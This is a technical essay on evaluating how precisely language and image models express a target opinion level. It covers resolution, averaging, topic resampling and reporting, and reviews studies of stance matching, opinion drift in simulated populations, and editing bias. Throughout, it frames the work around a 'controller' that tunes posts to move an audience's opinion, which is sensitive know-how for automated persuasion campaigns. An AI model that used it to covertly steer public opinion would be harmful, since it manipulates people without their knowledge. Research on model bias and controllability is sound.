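Resolution is the smallest difference between targets that reliably shows up in the posts. To measure it, an evaluator needs the scatter of single outputs, meaning the standard deviation of the scores of posts written for the same target. If the scatter *s* is the same at two neighbouring levels, is roughly normal, and their averages differ by *d*, a single post from the higher level outscores a single post from the lower one with probability

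$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both posts vary.

Suppose the compressed writer's scatter is 0.10. The averages for its first four targets are 0.20 apart, so if we take one post for each of two neighbouring targets, their scores are in the right order 92% of the time. The averages for 0.75 and 1 are only 0.10 apart, so the figure falls to 76%. For the three-position writer's posts for 0 and 0.25, the figure is 50%, no better than chance, whatever the scatter.

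The same arithmetic gives a rough count of usable levels. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes a gap of 0.23. The compressed writer's averages run from 0.15 to 0.85, which fits three such gaps, or four levels. Requiring only 76% would allow eight levels. The evaluator should choose the standard before seeing the scores, since the choice can double the count.

In a real test, the evaluator can skip the normal formula and compare every post for one target with every post for the next, counting how often the post with the higher target scores higher. Alternatively, readers can compare the pairs. The targets should be closer together than the smallest difference the model is supposed to express. Plotting all the scores against their targets also helps show whether the model can express only a few positions. If so, the plot looks like a staircase, with flat stretches where changing the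 target has no effect.

Zhou and colleagues express differences in their attribute ratings as probabilities of this kind. A gap of 100 points means that the judge picks the higher-rated text 64% of the time. They sorted sentences into ten bins by anger, with averages about 140 points apart, a gap that corresponds to 69%. The example for one bin is "I'm quite upset about this" and the example for the next, angrier bin is "We're not on the same page", though many people would rate the first as angrier.

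### Averages look better than posts

Averaging several posts for each target makes the scatter look smaller without improving the model. With a scatter of 0.10 and a gap of 0.10, single posts come out in the right order 76% of the time, averages of three posts 89%, and averages of ten 99%. A controller publishes one post at a time, so its audience sees individual posts rather than the average.

The statistics for the compressed writer were also calculated from averages. If its single posts had a scatter of 0.10, their Pearson correlation would be 0.93 instead of 0.994, and their mean absolute error would be 0.12 instead of 0.09. Only 48% of the posts would land within 0.10 of their target.

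Those misses matter for a gradual strategy. Suppose a controller wants a post at 0.45 for an audience that ignores anything above 0.5. If it sets the compressed writer's target to 0.45, the average post scores 0.49 and about 48% of posts overshoot 0.5. Lowering the target to 0.39 to correct for the compression cuts this to 31%. The remaining overshoots come from scatter, which changing the target can't remove.

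Averaging can keep repeated outputs from being counted as extra positions, which is why Yang and colleagues averaged the three scores at each position before computing their correlation and slope. Their plots also show the standard deviation of the three scores. Zhou and colleagues' calibration error compares the average rating at each level with the ideal one, so they report the scatter separately, and readers need both statistics.

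When a study gives only averages and the variation between repeats, readers can estimate the error of single measurements. Bland and Altman did this for two breathing meters. The differences between the meters had a standard deviation of 38.8 litres per minute for single readings and 33.2 for averages of two. Adding back the variation between repeats gave 37.7, close to the figure for single readings.

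Some of the scatter comes from the raters. If the total scatter is 0.10 and each post's panel score has a standard error of 0.05, the writer's own scatter is about 0.087.

The test should use the temperature that someone running the system would use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce scatter, because this changes the model's behaviour and can replace random variation with bias. For example, a model at temperature 0 may return nearly the same post whenever the target is 0.7, and that post may score 0.9.

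### Resampling topics

A slope of 0.72 from one test might be 0.65 or 0.80 in another, so the report should give an interval around it. The usual formulas for that interval treat every post as independent, but posts about the same proposition tend to share errors. If a model leans towards compulsory voting, all its posts on that proposition will probably score a little high, and another hundred posts would only measure the same lean more precisely.

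A standard correction from survey research, the design effect, shows how much this costs. If each topic supplies *m* posts, and a share *ρ* of the variance in the errors comes from differences between topics, the variance of the average error grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Suppose a test has ten topics with 30 posts each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The factor is 6.8, so the 300 posts give about as much information as 44 independent ones. Doubling the posts per topic raises that to 47, while doubling the topics instead raises it to 88.

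Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with maths problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. When 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals, which treat all the problems as independent, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

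The remedy is to resample whole topics. The evaluator draws ten topics at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, keeps all the posts for each one drawn, and recomputes the slope. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. Yang and colleagues did this 5,000 times with their ten propositions. With so few topics, even these intervals tend to be too narrow. In Qiu's test with ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the right score 85% of the time. With a single topic, there is nothing to resample, so the results apply only to that topic.

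Identifying the groups takes some care. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judge models react to rewording, reports that an earlier version of its analysis inferred the groups from test item names and wrongly treated two tasks as ungrouped. Correcting the error changed none of its conclusions, so grouping doesn't always matter much. In a stance test, "voting should be compulsory" and "voting should be voluntary" should count as one topic.

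To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same propositions and targets and analyse the difference between their errors on each pair, as Miller recommends. Some propositions are hard for every model, and taking the difference removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

Repeating the scoring has similar limits. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates them with simulated ratings of learners' emails. Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.91 to 0.94). But when variation across other reasonable prompts and judges counted as error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 for ranking the emails and 0.67 for placing them at the right level. Running the same judge five times raised the ranking reliability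 to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two judges raised it to 0.88.

### What a full report should contain

A model can match its targets and still change things nobody asked it to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, harder to read and slightly longer, then measured separately how far each rewrite over- or undershot the request and how far it drifted in other respects. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, but even in the best case, Llama 3.3 70B, the unrequested change was typically about 0.72 times the size of the total change. A stance test needs a similar check for unrequested changes in length and tone at each target.

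A report with the following items would let a reader check the verdict and reach a different one.

| Item | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| The largest acceptable error and the required resolution, fixed before the test | Whether the evaluator chose the standard to fit the results |
| The number of propositions, the targets, and the posts and refusals at each target | Whether the test covered the whole scale, and which posts are missing |
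| Who or what scored the posts, and how well the scorers agreed | How much of the error may come from the scoring |
| The mean score, signed error and scatter at each target | Where on the scale the model fails |
| A plot of every single post's score against its target | Staircases, outliers and posts on the wrong side |
| Rank correlation, slope and intercept | Order and compression |
| Mean absolute error for single posts, beside the figure for always writing a neutral post | Whether the model beats ignoring the target |
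| How often single posts for neighbouring targets come out in the right order | How many levels the model can really express |
| Results for each proposition, with intervals from resampling propositions | Whether the result would hold on a new topic |
| The main results under a second plausible spacing of the scale | Whether the verdict depends on how labels became numbers |
| Average length and tone at each target | Whether readers may be responding to something other than stance |
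| The prompts, posts and raw scores | Everything else |

If there is room for only two figures, the most useful are the mean absolute error for single posts and the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order. The compressed writer would get 0.12 and 88%. The three-position writer would get 0.10 and 75% if its posts had no scatter. Its share would be 75% because two of its four neighbouring pairs are ties, which a reader could only guess at.

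## What tests of text have found

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of matching. GPT-4o-mini wrote 630 responses on ten propositions, with targets from −1 (full opposition) to 1 (full support), and GPT-5.4-mini scored them blind. The correlation between targets and scores was 0.959, the slope was 0.928, and the mean absolute error was 0.144, equivalent to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

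A writer that took a neutral position whatever the target would have had an error of 0.52 on the two-unit scale, so GPT-4o-mini was clearly following its instructions. But no person scored the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that human readers might perceive the stances differently.

### Results by topic

The table gives five of the ten propositions, including the best and worst results on each measure.

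| Proposition | Correlation | Slope | Mean absolute error (two-unit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media brings more harm than good | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.134 |
| We should subsidize journalism | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.133 |
| Entrapment should be legalized | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.167 |
| We should introduce compulsory voting | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.145 |
| We should adopt atheism | 0.934 | 0.849 | 0.169 |

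Compression was negligible on the topic of social media but noticeable on atheism, where moving the target from one end of the scale to the other raised the fitted score by 1.70 instead of 2. Testing only on social media would have overstated the model's performance.

An earlier version of the test used 201 positions on compulsory voting and found a correlation of 0.967 and a slope of about 0.86. The extra positions added little because each of the ten verbal instructions covered about twenty of them.

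A writer can also reach a high correlation with only a few distinct positions. By the formula in the previous section, a perfectly consistent writer with three positions would reach 0.943, and one with four would reach 0.968. Their mean absolute errors on the two-unit scale would be about 0.167 and 0.125. GPT-4o-mini, with a correlation of 0.959, falls between them on both measures.

These figures could come from a writer that can express only three or four positions, or from one that can express ten with some random scatter. Only a test of resolution could show which explanation is right.

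### Where the error comes from

The published figures are detailed enough to show roughly what kind of error the model made. Mean squared error, the square of the root mean squared error, is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + (1 - \text{slope})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T) + s^2$$

Here *b* is the mean signed error, *T* is the target, and *s* is the scatter of the scores around the fitted line. Yang and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 0.173, so the total mean squared error is 0.0299. The 21 targets have a variance of 0.367, so compression contributes 0.072² × 0.367, or 0.0019. The slope and correlation imply that *s*² is about 0.0276. That leaves about 0.0004 for *b*², so the mean signed error is about 0.02, either positive or negative. Because the published figures are rounded, its size could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03.

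Scatter around the line therefore accounts for more than 90% of the squared error, so requesting more extreme positions to correct for compression would barely reduce that error. Using only ten instructions causes little of the scatter. If each instruction covers an equal share of the scale, a writer that followed them perfectly would still have a mean squared error of about 0.003. The rest of the scatter comes from the writer, the judge, or any curve in the relationship.

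All these figures describe averages of three responses. The typical error of a single response is about 0.29 on the two-unit scale if the scatter is entirely random variation between responses, and stays at 0.17 if none of it is random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range is about 0.09 to 0.15. For a controller that targets 0.45 and loses its audience above 0.5, errors of that size would put roughly 28% to 37% of posts over the limit, assuming that posts are normally distributed around the target.

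The test conditions were also fairly easy, because the model wrote without conversation history or stored arguments. In the full system, the model receives recent messages and a selection of arguments, often from both sides, and writes a reply to an opponent. The opponent's message might pull the reply towards or away from the opponent's position, and this test could not detect that.

The finding of almost no directional bias depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini both come from OpenAI, so they may share errors that hide a bias. In another check in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini extracted claims from 97 of 100 short arguments and identified the correct side for 94 of those 97. But its ratings of how strong the arguments were had almost no correlation (0.089) with people's ratings of their quality. A model's success at recognizing which side a text is on is therefore poor evidence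 that it can grade the text. This result doesn't discredit the stance scores, because they measure degree of support rather than argument quality.

### Small errors that add up

Akbar and colleagues ran a similar test inside a simulation, where errors feed into later opinions. Twenty simulated residents of Aldenvale, a fictional town, argue about whether to expand rail or keep roads. Each resident's support for rail is a number from 0 to 1. Software turns that number into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and a language model uses the phrase to write a comment of one or two sentences. In a separate call, the same model estimates the number from the comment. The other residents then update their opinions using this estimate.

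Four models each wrote and read 14,000 comments in the main comparison. The table gives the correlation between the speaker's number and the estimate. It also gives the consensus reached in separate runs, where the residents had almost no attachment to their initial opinions. Those opinions averaged 0.50, so the consensus should have been close to 0.50.

| Model | Correlation | Consensus | Pattern of errors |
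|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Exaggerated both sides |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.96 | 0.44 | Exaggerated both sides |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.15 | Exaggerated support for roads only |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.01 | Shifted everything towards roads |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, but the population ended close to where it should have been with GPT-5.4-mini and strongly in favour of roads with Claude. The GPT models' errors in one direction mostly cancelled their errors in the other, while the errors from Claude and Llama pushed opinion in the same direction every round.

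The update rule explains why one-sided errors matter so much. A resident with opinion *b* who hears a comment that the model reads as *e* moves to

$$b' = b + \eta\,(e - b) + \rho\,(b_0 - b)$$

where *b*<sub>0</sub> is the resident's initial opinion, *η* is the weight on what they hear, and *ρ* is the strength of the pull back to where they started. Suppose everyone agrees at *b*, and the model reads every comment too low by a constant amount *δ*. Each comment then lowers opinions by *ηδ*, while the initial opinion pulls them back up by *ρ*(*b*<sub>0</sub> − *b*). The two balance when

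$$b_0 - b = \frac{\eta}{\rho}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{0.3\,\kappa}$$

where *κ* is the residents' stubbornness and 0.3 comes from the rate at which they forget old comments. In the consensus runs, *κ* was 0.1, so the error is multiplied by 33. Misreading every comment by just 0.01 would move the consensus by 0.33. For residents with a *κ* of 16, the same misreading would move it by only 0.002.

The actual errors varied, and some were much larger than 0.01. For example, when Claude wrote comments for a resident at 0.35, it rated them 0.24 on average. The calculation still fits what happened when Akbar and colleagues added stubborn residents. Final opinions then stayed close to the theoretical predictions for all four models (*R*² of 0.93 to 0.99), including the two that had drifted furthest.

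Residents with a *κ* of 0.1 believe nearly everything they hear. People are less pliable, so the drift to 0.01 does not predict what a campaign could do. But the drift does show why the signed error at each target matters, even when the correlation is high. A controller that used such a model to estimate its audience's opinions would also get them wrong.

### What the Aldenvale test leaves open

Because the same model wrote and read the comments, we can't tell which step introduced the errors. Akbar and colleagues suggest having one model read another's comments, which would help separate writing errors from reading errors.

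The models seem to have understood their assigned positions. Each round, every resident also stated their position from 0 to 100 in response to a separate prompt, and these answers correlated with the underlying numbers at 0.98 to 0.99. The readings of the comments correlated slightly less well, so some information was probably lost in writing or reading the comments.

The researchers did calibrate the reading step against human judgment. One person assigned a number to each of 100 generated comments, such as 0.8 for a clear but not absolute lean towards rail. The researchers used 80 of these to adjust each model's estimates with a single setting, *τ*:

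$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\tau}\right)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and *σ* converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. For GPT-5.4, *τ* was 2.15, which turns an estimate of 0.9 into 0.74 and one of 0.1 into 0.26. On the other 20 comments, this adjustment cut calibration error, the typical gap between estimates and labels, from 0.103 to 0.046. For Llama 4 Scout, the error fell only from 0.040 to 0.034.

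This adjustment treats both sides alike and always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can correct exaggeration but not a lean towards roads. Llama had the lowest calibration error before the adjustment and the worst drift after it. The calibration figures are rough because they come from only 20 comments and one person's labels.

The drift towards roads appeared on an invented question, so it doesn't require a strong prior opinion about the topic. But there was only one question, and rail was always at 1, so a preference for roads would look the same as a general tendency to score comments too low. Running the simulation again with roads at 1 would distinguish them. The two sides also aren't true opposites. A resident could want to expand rail and keep the roads, and a comment saying so has no obvious place on the scale.

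### Asking for two things at once

A campaign would probably want a post to be persuasive, funny or suited to a particular audience, as well as to express a position. Labroo and colleagues tested whether a second request interferes with the first. They asked three models to write arguments for 75 claims at five levels of persuasiveness, sometimes also specifying a level of humour. The table gives the average rank correlations for persuasiveness, with GPT-4.1 again as the judge.

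| Request | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness alone | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| With humour fixed at one level | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| With humour varying at random | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With five texts, a correlation of 0.5 means they are substantially out of order. For example, the least persuasive text could have swapped places with the middle one, and the top two with each other.

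Some of the drop in the bottom row may come from the judge. When humour varies, GPT-4.1 has to compare a funny argument with a serious one, and the joke might count for or against the argument. This matters less when all five arguments have the same requested level of humour. Control still got much worse in that condition, so the models writing the arguments were probably part of the cause.

Adding a second request, about humour, affected Gemma and Llama differently. When the prompt asked for no humour, Gemma's correlation for persuasiveness was 0.96, almost as high as without the second request. It fell to 0.77 when the prompt asked for as much humour as possible, perhaps because jokes left less room to vary the argument. Llama's correlation was only 0.52 even when the prompt asked for no humour, so the presence of another instruction seems to have been enough to lower it.

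Control of assertiveness in arguments also fell when formality varied at random, from 0.75 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.99 to 0.85 for Gemma and from 0.98 to 0.93 for Qwen. Assertiveness is closer to vehemence, which people often confuse with stance.

The human check on GPT-4.1's judging was weak. Three people saw its ranking of the texts and said whether they agreed. People who see an answer first are more likely to accept it, so it would have been better to have them rank the texts without seeing GPT-4.1's ranking.

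None of these results measures control of stance, but asking for persuasiveness could plausibly interfere with an opinion target. A post at 0.75 needs an unanswered reservation, and a model prompted to be as persuasive as possible may answer the reservation or leave it out, which would move the post to 1.

An evaluator could test whether persuasiveness interferes with matching an opinion target by requesting posts for every combination of five targets and three levels of persuasiveness. Raters would score each post's stance without seeing either request. If the slope of scored stance against target and the average score at each target stayed the same at all three levels, persuasiveness would not be interfering. If only the highly persuasive posts for 0.75 moved up to 1, a controller could not both hit that target and be as persuasive as possible.

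### Directional bias in edited posts

When someone asks a model to polish a post without changing its meaning, the target is the original post's stance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used such requests to look for directional bias. They had nine models improve human-written tweets and turn arguments from the internet into posts, instructing them to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The two tasks covered 13 topics in total.

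The researchers scored the texts with five embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human-written texts labelled "in favour" and separately averaged those for texts labelled "against". A new text's score depends on which average it is closer to, and by how much. The final score, from 0 to 1, combines the five results, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The score was on the correct side for about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments.

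The main measure was the score of the edited post minus the score of the original. Gemma 3 12B shifted tweets towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Most other models showed similar patterns, though some shifts were too small to be statistically significant.

The size of these shifts is hard to interpret because the score is only a classifier's confidence. In one example, someone wrote a wry tweet with a feminist hashtag, saying that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B turned it into a proud declaration of support for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The new version may be more supportive, but it is also much easier to classify. But clearer writing should raise the scores of supporting posts and lower those of opposing posts, so clarity alone doesn't explain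 why the average moves in one direction.

### Posts that changed sides

Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded edited posts that ended up on the other side from their main analysis, reasoning that users would be unlikely to publish them. They report these cases separately. The cases are easier to interpret because they depend only on which side a text takes. The table gives the share of posts that changed sides for two of the models.

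| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

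Some of these are obvious failures. Given a tweet with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder, Llama 3.1 8B returned one with #ProChoice. Ministral 3 8B turned a sarcastic tweet calling climate change a hoax into a call for climate action, probably because it failed to detect the sarcasm.

Others may come from the scorer, which has no category for neutral texts. Gemma 3 12B rewrote a tweet saying that Jesus wasn't real as a post about his undeniable impact on history, "Whether you believe in his divinity or not". The scorer gave this 0.11, which means strong opposition to atheism, although many readers would call it neutral. If a model often tones down hostile posts until they take no side, the scorer must still rate them as for or against. The researchers ran into this limitation in a later experiment, where many texts were neutral and they had to use a different method.

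When the researchers told the models to adopt various ideological viewpoints, the measured shifts changed in the expected directions. For example, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. The scorer can therefore detect real changes in stance, but it may still report a shift when an edit preserves the original stance. Human ratings of a few hundred original and edited posts would show how much of the bias is real.

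If the editing bias is real, asking a model for its opinion doesn't reliably predict it. The researchers had each model write a statement about each topic. Across models and topics, the stance of those statements correlated only at 0.41 with the direction and size of the editing bias, so one explains about 17% of the variation in the other. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits tended to move posts against it.

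These shifts seem to conflict with the tiny mean signed error in the test by Yang and colleagues, but the tasks differ. An editing model must infer the position from a short and sometimes sarcastic post, while that test's prompts stated it in words. A controller's task is closer to the second, so its posts may well be less biased than edited ones. The scoring methods also differ, and either could be wrong. Atheism was unusual in both studies, with the lowest slope in one and a reversed bias in the other. Signed errors for each topic would show whether the generated texts leaned against atheism too.

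### How a network could amplify the bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if many people on a social network used the same biased editor. As in Aldenvale, each person's opinion is a mix of their initial opinion and what they hear from others. In the simplest version, everyone uses the editor, everyone is equally stubborn, and influence is evenly balanced across the network. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the bias from editing everyone's initial opinion once, multiplied by

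$$\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda + (1 - \lambda)(1 - m)}$$

Here *λ* is the weight people give their initial opinions. The editor pulls every post towards a fixed point, and *m* is the share of the post's distance from that point that remains after editing. When *m* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.1, the network multiplies the bias from a single edit by 4.7. When *λ* is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.91, so the final shift is slightly smaller than that bias.

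The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, using the pattern of shifts they had measured for Gemma 3 12B on abortion. With 60% of users editing their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. This ratio doesn't show how far opinions moved, because if the average bias were 0.01, the final shift would still be less than 0.1.

Only the network and the measured shifts in the simulation came from real data. The opinions were invented, and the model assumes that people absorb the edited versions of one another's posts at each of 100 steps. If the scorer exaggerates the editing bias, that error also affects the simulation. The result is a good reason to measure small biases carefully, but it doesn't show that AI editing has shifted opinion on any real platform.

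### One sentence in Grok's instructions

Bias can also come from the prompt. X has an "Explain this post" button that asks xAI's model Grok for background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the feature's published instructions to 78 old tweets about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each tweet five times, and Grok produced three statements per run, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then labelled each statement as for abortion, against it or neutral.

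For pro-choice tweets, 35% of the statements supported the tweet's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated statements about the same tweet, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed the four guidelines in the prompt one at a time. Most of the imbalance came from one guideline, a sentence that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" and didn't mention abortion. Including it increased the gap by an estimated 20 points (interval 11 to 28). Without it, they found no statistically significant bias in either direction.

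The labels need some caution because the examples given to GPT-5.4 count some factual statements as taking a side, such as a comparison of the risks of abortion and childbirth. A statement can therefore be labeled pro-life or pro-choice without expressing an opinion. The tweets were also from 2016 and covered only one topic. Even so, the before-and-after comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the guideline changed the output, because it uses the same judge and the same tweets.

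In a test of opinion targets, an instruction to be "bold" or "original" could similarly shift the posts. An evaluator can check for this by running the prompt with and without each sentence that isn't about the target.

### How old the tested models are

All the models in these tests are behind the strongest models of December 2026. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the text in the most direct test, dates from July 2024. Labroo and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues used for editing have 8 to 70 billion. The ninth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is more recent, as are the models in the Aldenvale simulation.

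In the editing tests, the four models that reason before they answer reversed the position of 17% to 36% of tweets opposing feminism, compared with 42% to 61% for the other five models. The gap on climate change was similar. These results give some idea of how much models might improve. Reasoning may help a model notice sarcasm or check that it has kept the meaning. However, one of the four, gpt-oss-20b, refused 8.9% of requests to improve tweets, while the other eight models refused less than 2%, so it may have avoided some of the hardest cases.

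Reasoning didn't help on every topic. On gun control, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b changed the side of 37% of opposing arguments, the highest rate of any model. Larger models weren't consistently better either. The larger Llama and Gemma models changed fewer anti-feminist tweets than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen model changed more.

Repeating the most direct test with a current model would take little effort, because Yang and colleagues have released their code and the test needs only 630 short texts. If ten people scored each text, the resulting 6,300 ratings would show, for the first time on these propositions, whether readers' scores match the judge's.

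## Images and video

A controller that picks an opinion target of 0.7 could also send it to an image or video generator. There is much less evidence on whether the output would express 0.7 than there is for text, partly because it is hard to say what position a picture expresses.

### Why a picture's stance is hard to fix

A supporter of compulsory voting could post a photograph of a long queue outside a polling station to show how much people value elections, and an opponent could post the same photograph to show that people vote without being forced. The photograph supports neither side without a caption or an audience that already shares an interpretation.

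The audience can even reverse a picture's meaning. In *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,184 climate memes from Reddit by whether the creator seemed sceptical of climate change, convinced it is real, or neither. They labelled 83.5% of the memes from the forum r/TheRightCantMeme as sceptical. But people post memes there to mock them, so a meme created to express scepticism could express the opposite in that forum.

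People usually agree on which side a meme takes. When two annotators labelled the same 200 memes, their kappa was 0.83. Strength is harder to judge because pictures have no ready equivalent of the phrases that weaken a written claim, such as "on balance" or "if the fines were small". An artist asked for mild opposition to compulsory voting might draw a voter in handcuffs, then soften the colours or make the handcuffs smaller. Those changes would mostly make the picture less vehement without changing its position.

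In *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation* (Lee, Han and Park, 2026), 200 Korean readers saw the headlines and opening sentences of nine news articles and classified each article as supportive, neutral or oppositional. They were right 30.7% of the time without a picture, 28.0% with the publisher's photograph, and 37.8% with a generated image designed to bring out the article's stance. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The generated images helped, but readers still struggled to tell three positions apart, and a controller needs finer levels than that.

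### Scoring the words, the picture and the caption

An image's stance can come entirely from the words in it. A generated meme with "Fines aren't freedom" printed across it shows that the model can produce a slogan, but not that it can express opposition through the picture itself.

In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection*, Vasilakes, Scarton and Zhao (2025) gave four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, the text of a tweet, its attached image, or both. In further tests, they blacked out either the words in the image or everything except the words.

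One of the models, Qwen2-VL, had a macro-F1 of 0.37 on images that contained words when it was not shown the tweet. Blacking out the words cut this to 0.19, while blacking out everything else cut it only to 0.32. The words filled just 28% of the image area on average. Their layout mattered too, since the model scored only 0.22 when it got the words as plain text. These were small, older models, and people may make more use of the rest of the picture.

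The same design works with human raters. For example, a model could produce a captioned meme about compulsory voting for an opinion target of 0.25, and ten people could rate each version.

| What raters see | Average score | Raters who give no number |
|---|---|---|
| Caption alone | 0.45 | 1 |
| Words in the image alone | 0.10 | 0 |
| Image with its words covered | 0.50 | 7 |
| Whole image | 0.10 | 0 |
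| Image and caption together | 0.25 | 0 |

The complete post matches its target only because a nearly neutral caption offsets a harsh slogan. Most raters can't place the picture alone on the opinion scale, so the result doesn't show whether the model can control the opinion an image expresses. Each version of the post needs different raters, because someone who has read the slogan will remember it after the evaluator covers it.

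A complete post can also express an opinion that none of its parts expresses alone. "Democracy at its finest" is praise on its own but sarcasm under a photograph of police arresting a voter. To test the picture's contribution, an evaluator can keep the caption and slogan fixed and change only the picture for each target. If the scores for the complete post stay the same, the pictures are not conveying the target opinion.

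Automatic scorers need especially careful checks when they judge images and video. Zhou, Peng and colleagues tested LLaVA, a vision-language model, on 235 of the memes. It chose the right label for 77% of them, but always answering "convinced" would have been right for 81%. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.57 when it also received a person's one-sentence explanation of the meme's message. Mistral, the text-only model inside LLaVA, reached 0.61 from that explanation without seeing the meme, because the person who wrote it had already done most of the interpretation.

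### From number to prompt to picture

Early image generators could not interpret an opinion value directly, so in *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, GPT-4 wrote the image prompts and two different generators drew the memes, one for 1.0 and the other for 0.1. The opinion value can be lost in either step, because the language model may write nearly the same prompt for 0.6 and 0.8, or the image generator may fail to draw the difference between the two prompts.

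Lee and colleagues used a more elaborate version, and their results suggest that the second step is a problem. A language model read an article and filled in a form with ten features of the image. Two were abstract (whose interests the image should serve and what associations it should evoke), and eight were concrete, such as which objects to include, the camera angle and the brightness. Another model then judged the article's stance from its text and the generated image.

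The judgments were right 74.6% of the time when the image generator received only the eight concrete features. Adding the associations lowered this to 72.5%, and adding both abstract features lowered it to 72.2%. But filling in the abstract features helped the language model choose better concrete ones. The generator apparently needs objects to draw, so the language model has to express the position through those objects.

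For an article that favoured a labour reform, the form specified an image of rusty chains breaking off a worker's wrists. It is unclear how to adapt this image for an article that supports the reform only mildly. Generated images made supportive and oppositional articles easier to classify than publishers' photographs did, but made neutral articles slightly harder to classify (F1 of 0.649, compared with 0.659 for the photographs). They may therefore make mild positions look more one-sided.

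An evaluator can find out whether an error comes from the prompt or the image generator by keeping the intermediate prompts and having people score them as text. If the prompts for 0.6 and 0.8 score 0.6 and 0.8 but both pictures score 0.9, the image generator introduced the error. Testing several prompts per target and several pictures per prompt would show which step causes more of the variation in the scores. Any words in the picture also need proofreading, because a generator that drops a "not" reverses the stance.

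### How ScoreDial aims at a number

*ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) controls how an image looks without describing the target number in words. It adjusts four visual qualities: how slip-resistant a tyre looks, how visually complex a room is, how appetizing food looks and how translucent soap is. It learns each quality from 100 to 479 images that people have rated, then uses regressor guidance, in which a scorer corrects the image as the generator makes it.

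1. The researchers fit a scorer, *R*, to the human ratings. An existing vision model converts each image into a list of numbers, and a simple regression uses the list to predict the rating on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. *R* scores a pool of training images, and the researchers use these scores to train an addition to the image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, that accepts a target *c* as an input.
3. To make a picture, the generator starts from random noise and removes it in 30 steps, using the target as a guide. At each step it also predicts what the finished picture will look like.
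4. After the first fifth of the steps, *R* starts scoring these predictions. The software calculates which small change to the prediction would reduce the gap between *R*'s score and *c* fastest, and makes it.
5. The generator continues from the corrected prediction. Each of these later steps includes two rounds of correction.

The correction is

$$z' = z - s\,\lVert z \rVert\,\hat{g}, \qquad s = \lambda\,|R(x) - c|\,w$$

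where *z* is the predicted picture in the generator's internal format, *x* is the same picture as an ordinary image, and *ĝ* is the direction in which the squared error grows fastest. *λ* sets the overall strength and is 0.4 for most of the process. The weight *w* falls from 1 towards 0.2 as the noise disappears.

Suppose the target is 0.7, *R* scores the prediction at 0.5, and *w* is 0.6. Then *s* is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.048, so the software shifts the prediction by 4.8% of its size. Once *R*'s score reaches 0.68, the shift is only 0.48%. The corrections shrink as the picture approaches its target, which helps prevent overshooting.

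### Hitting the number without changing the picture

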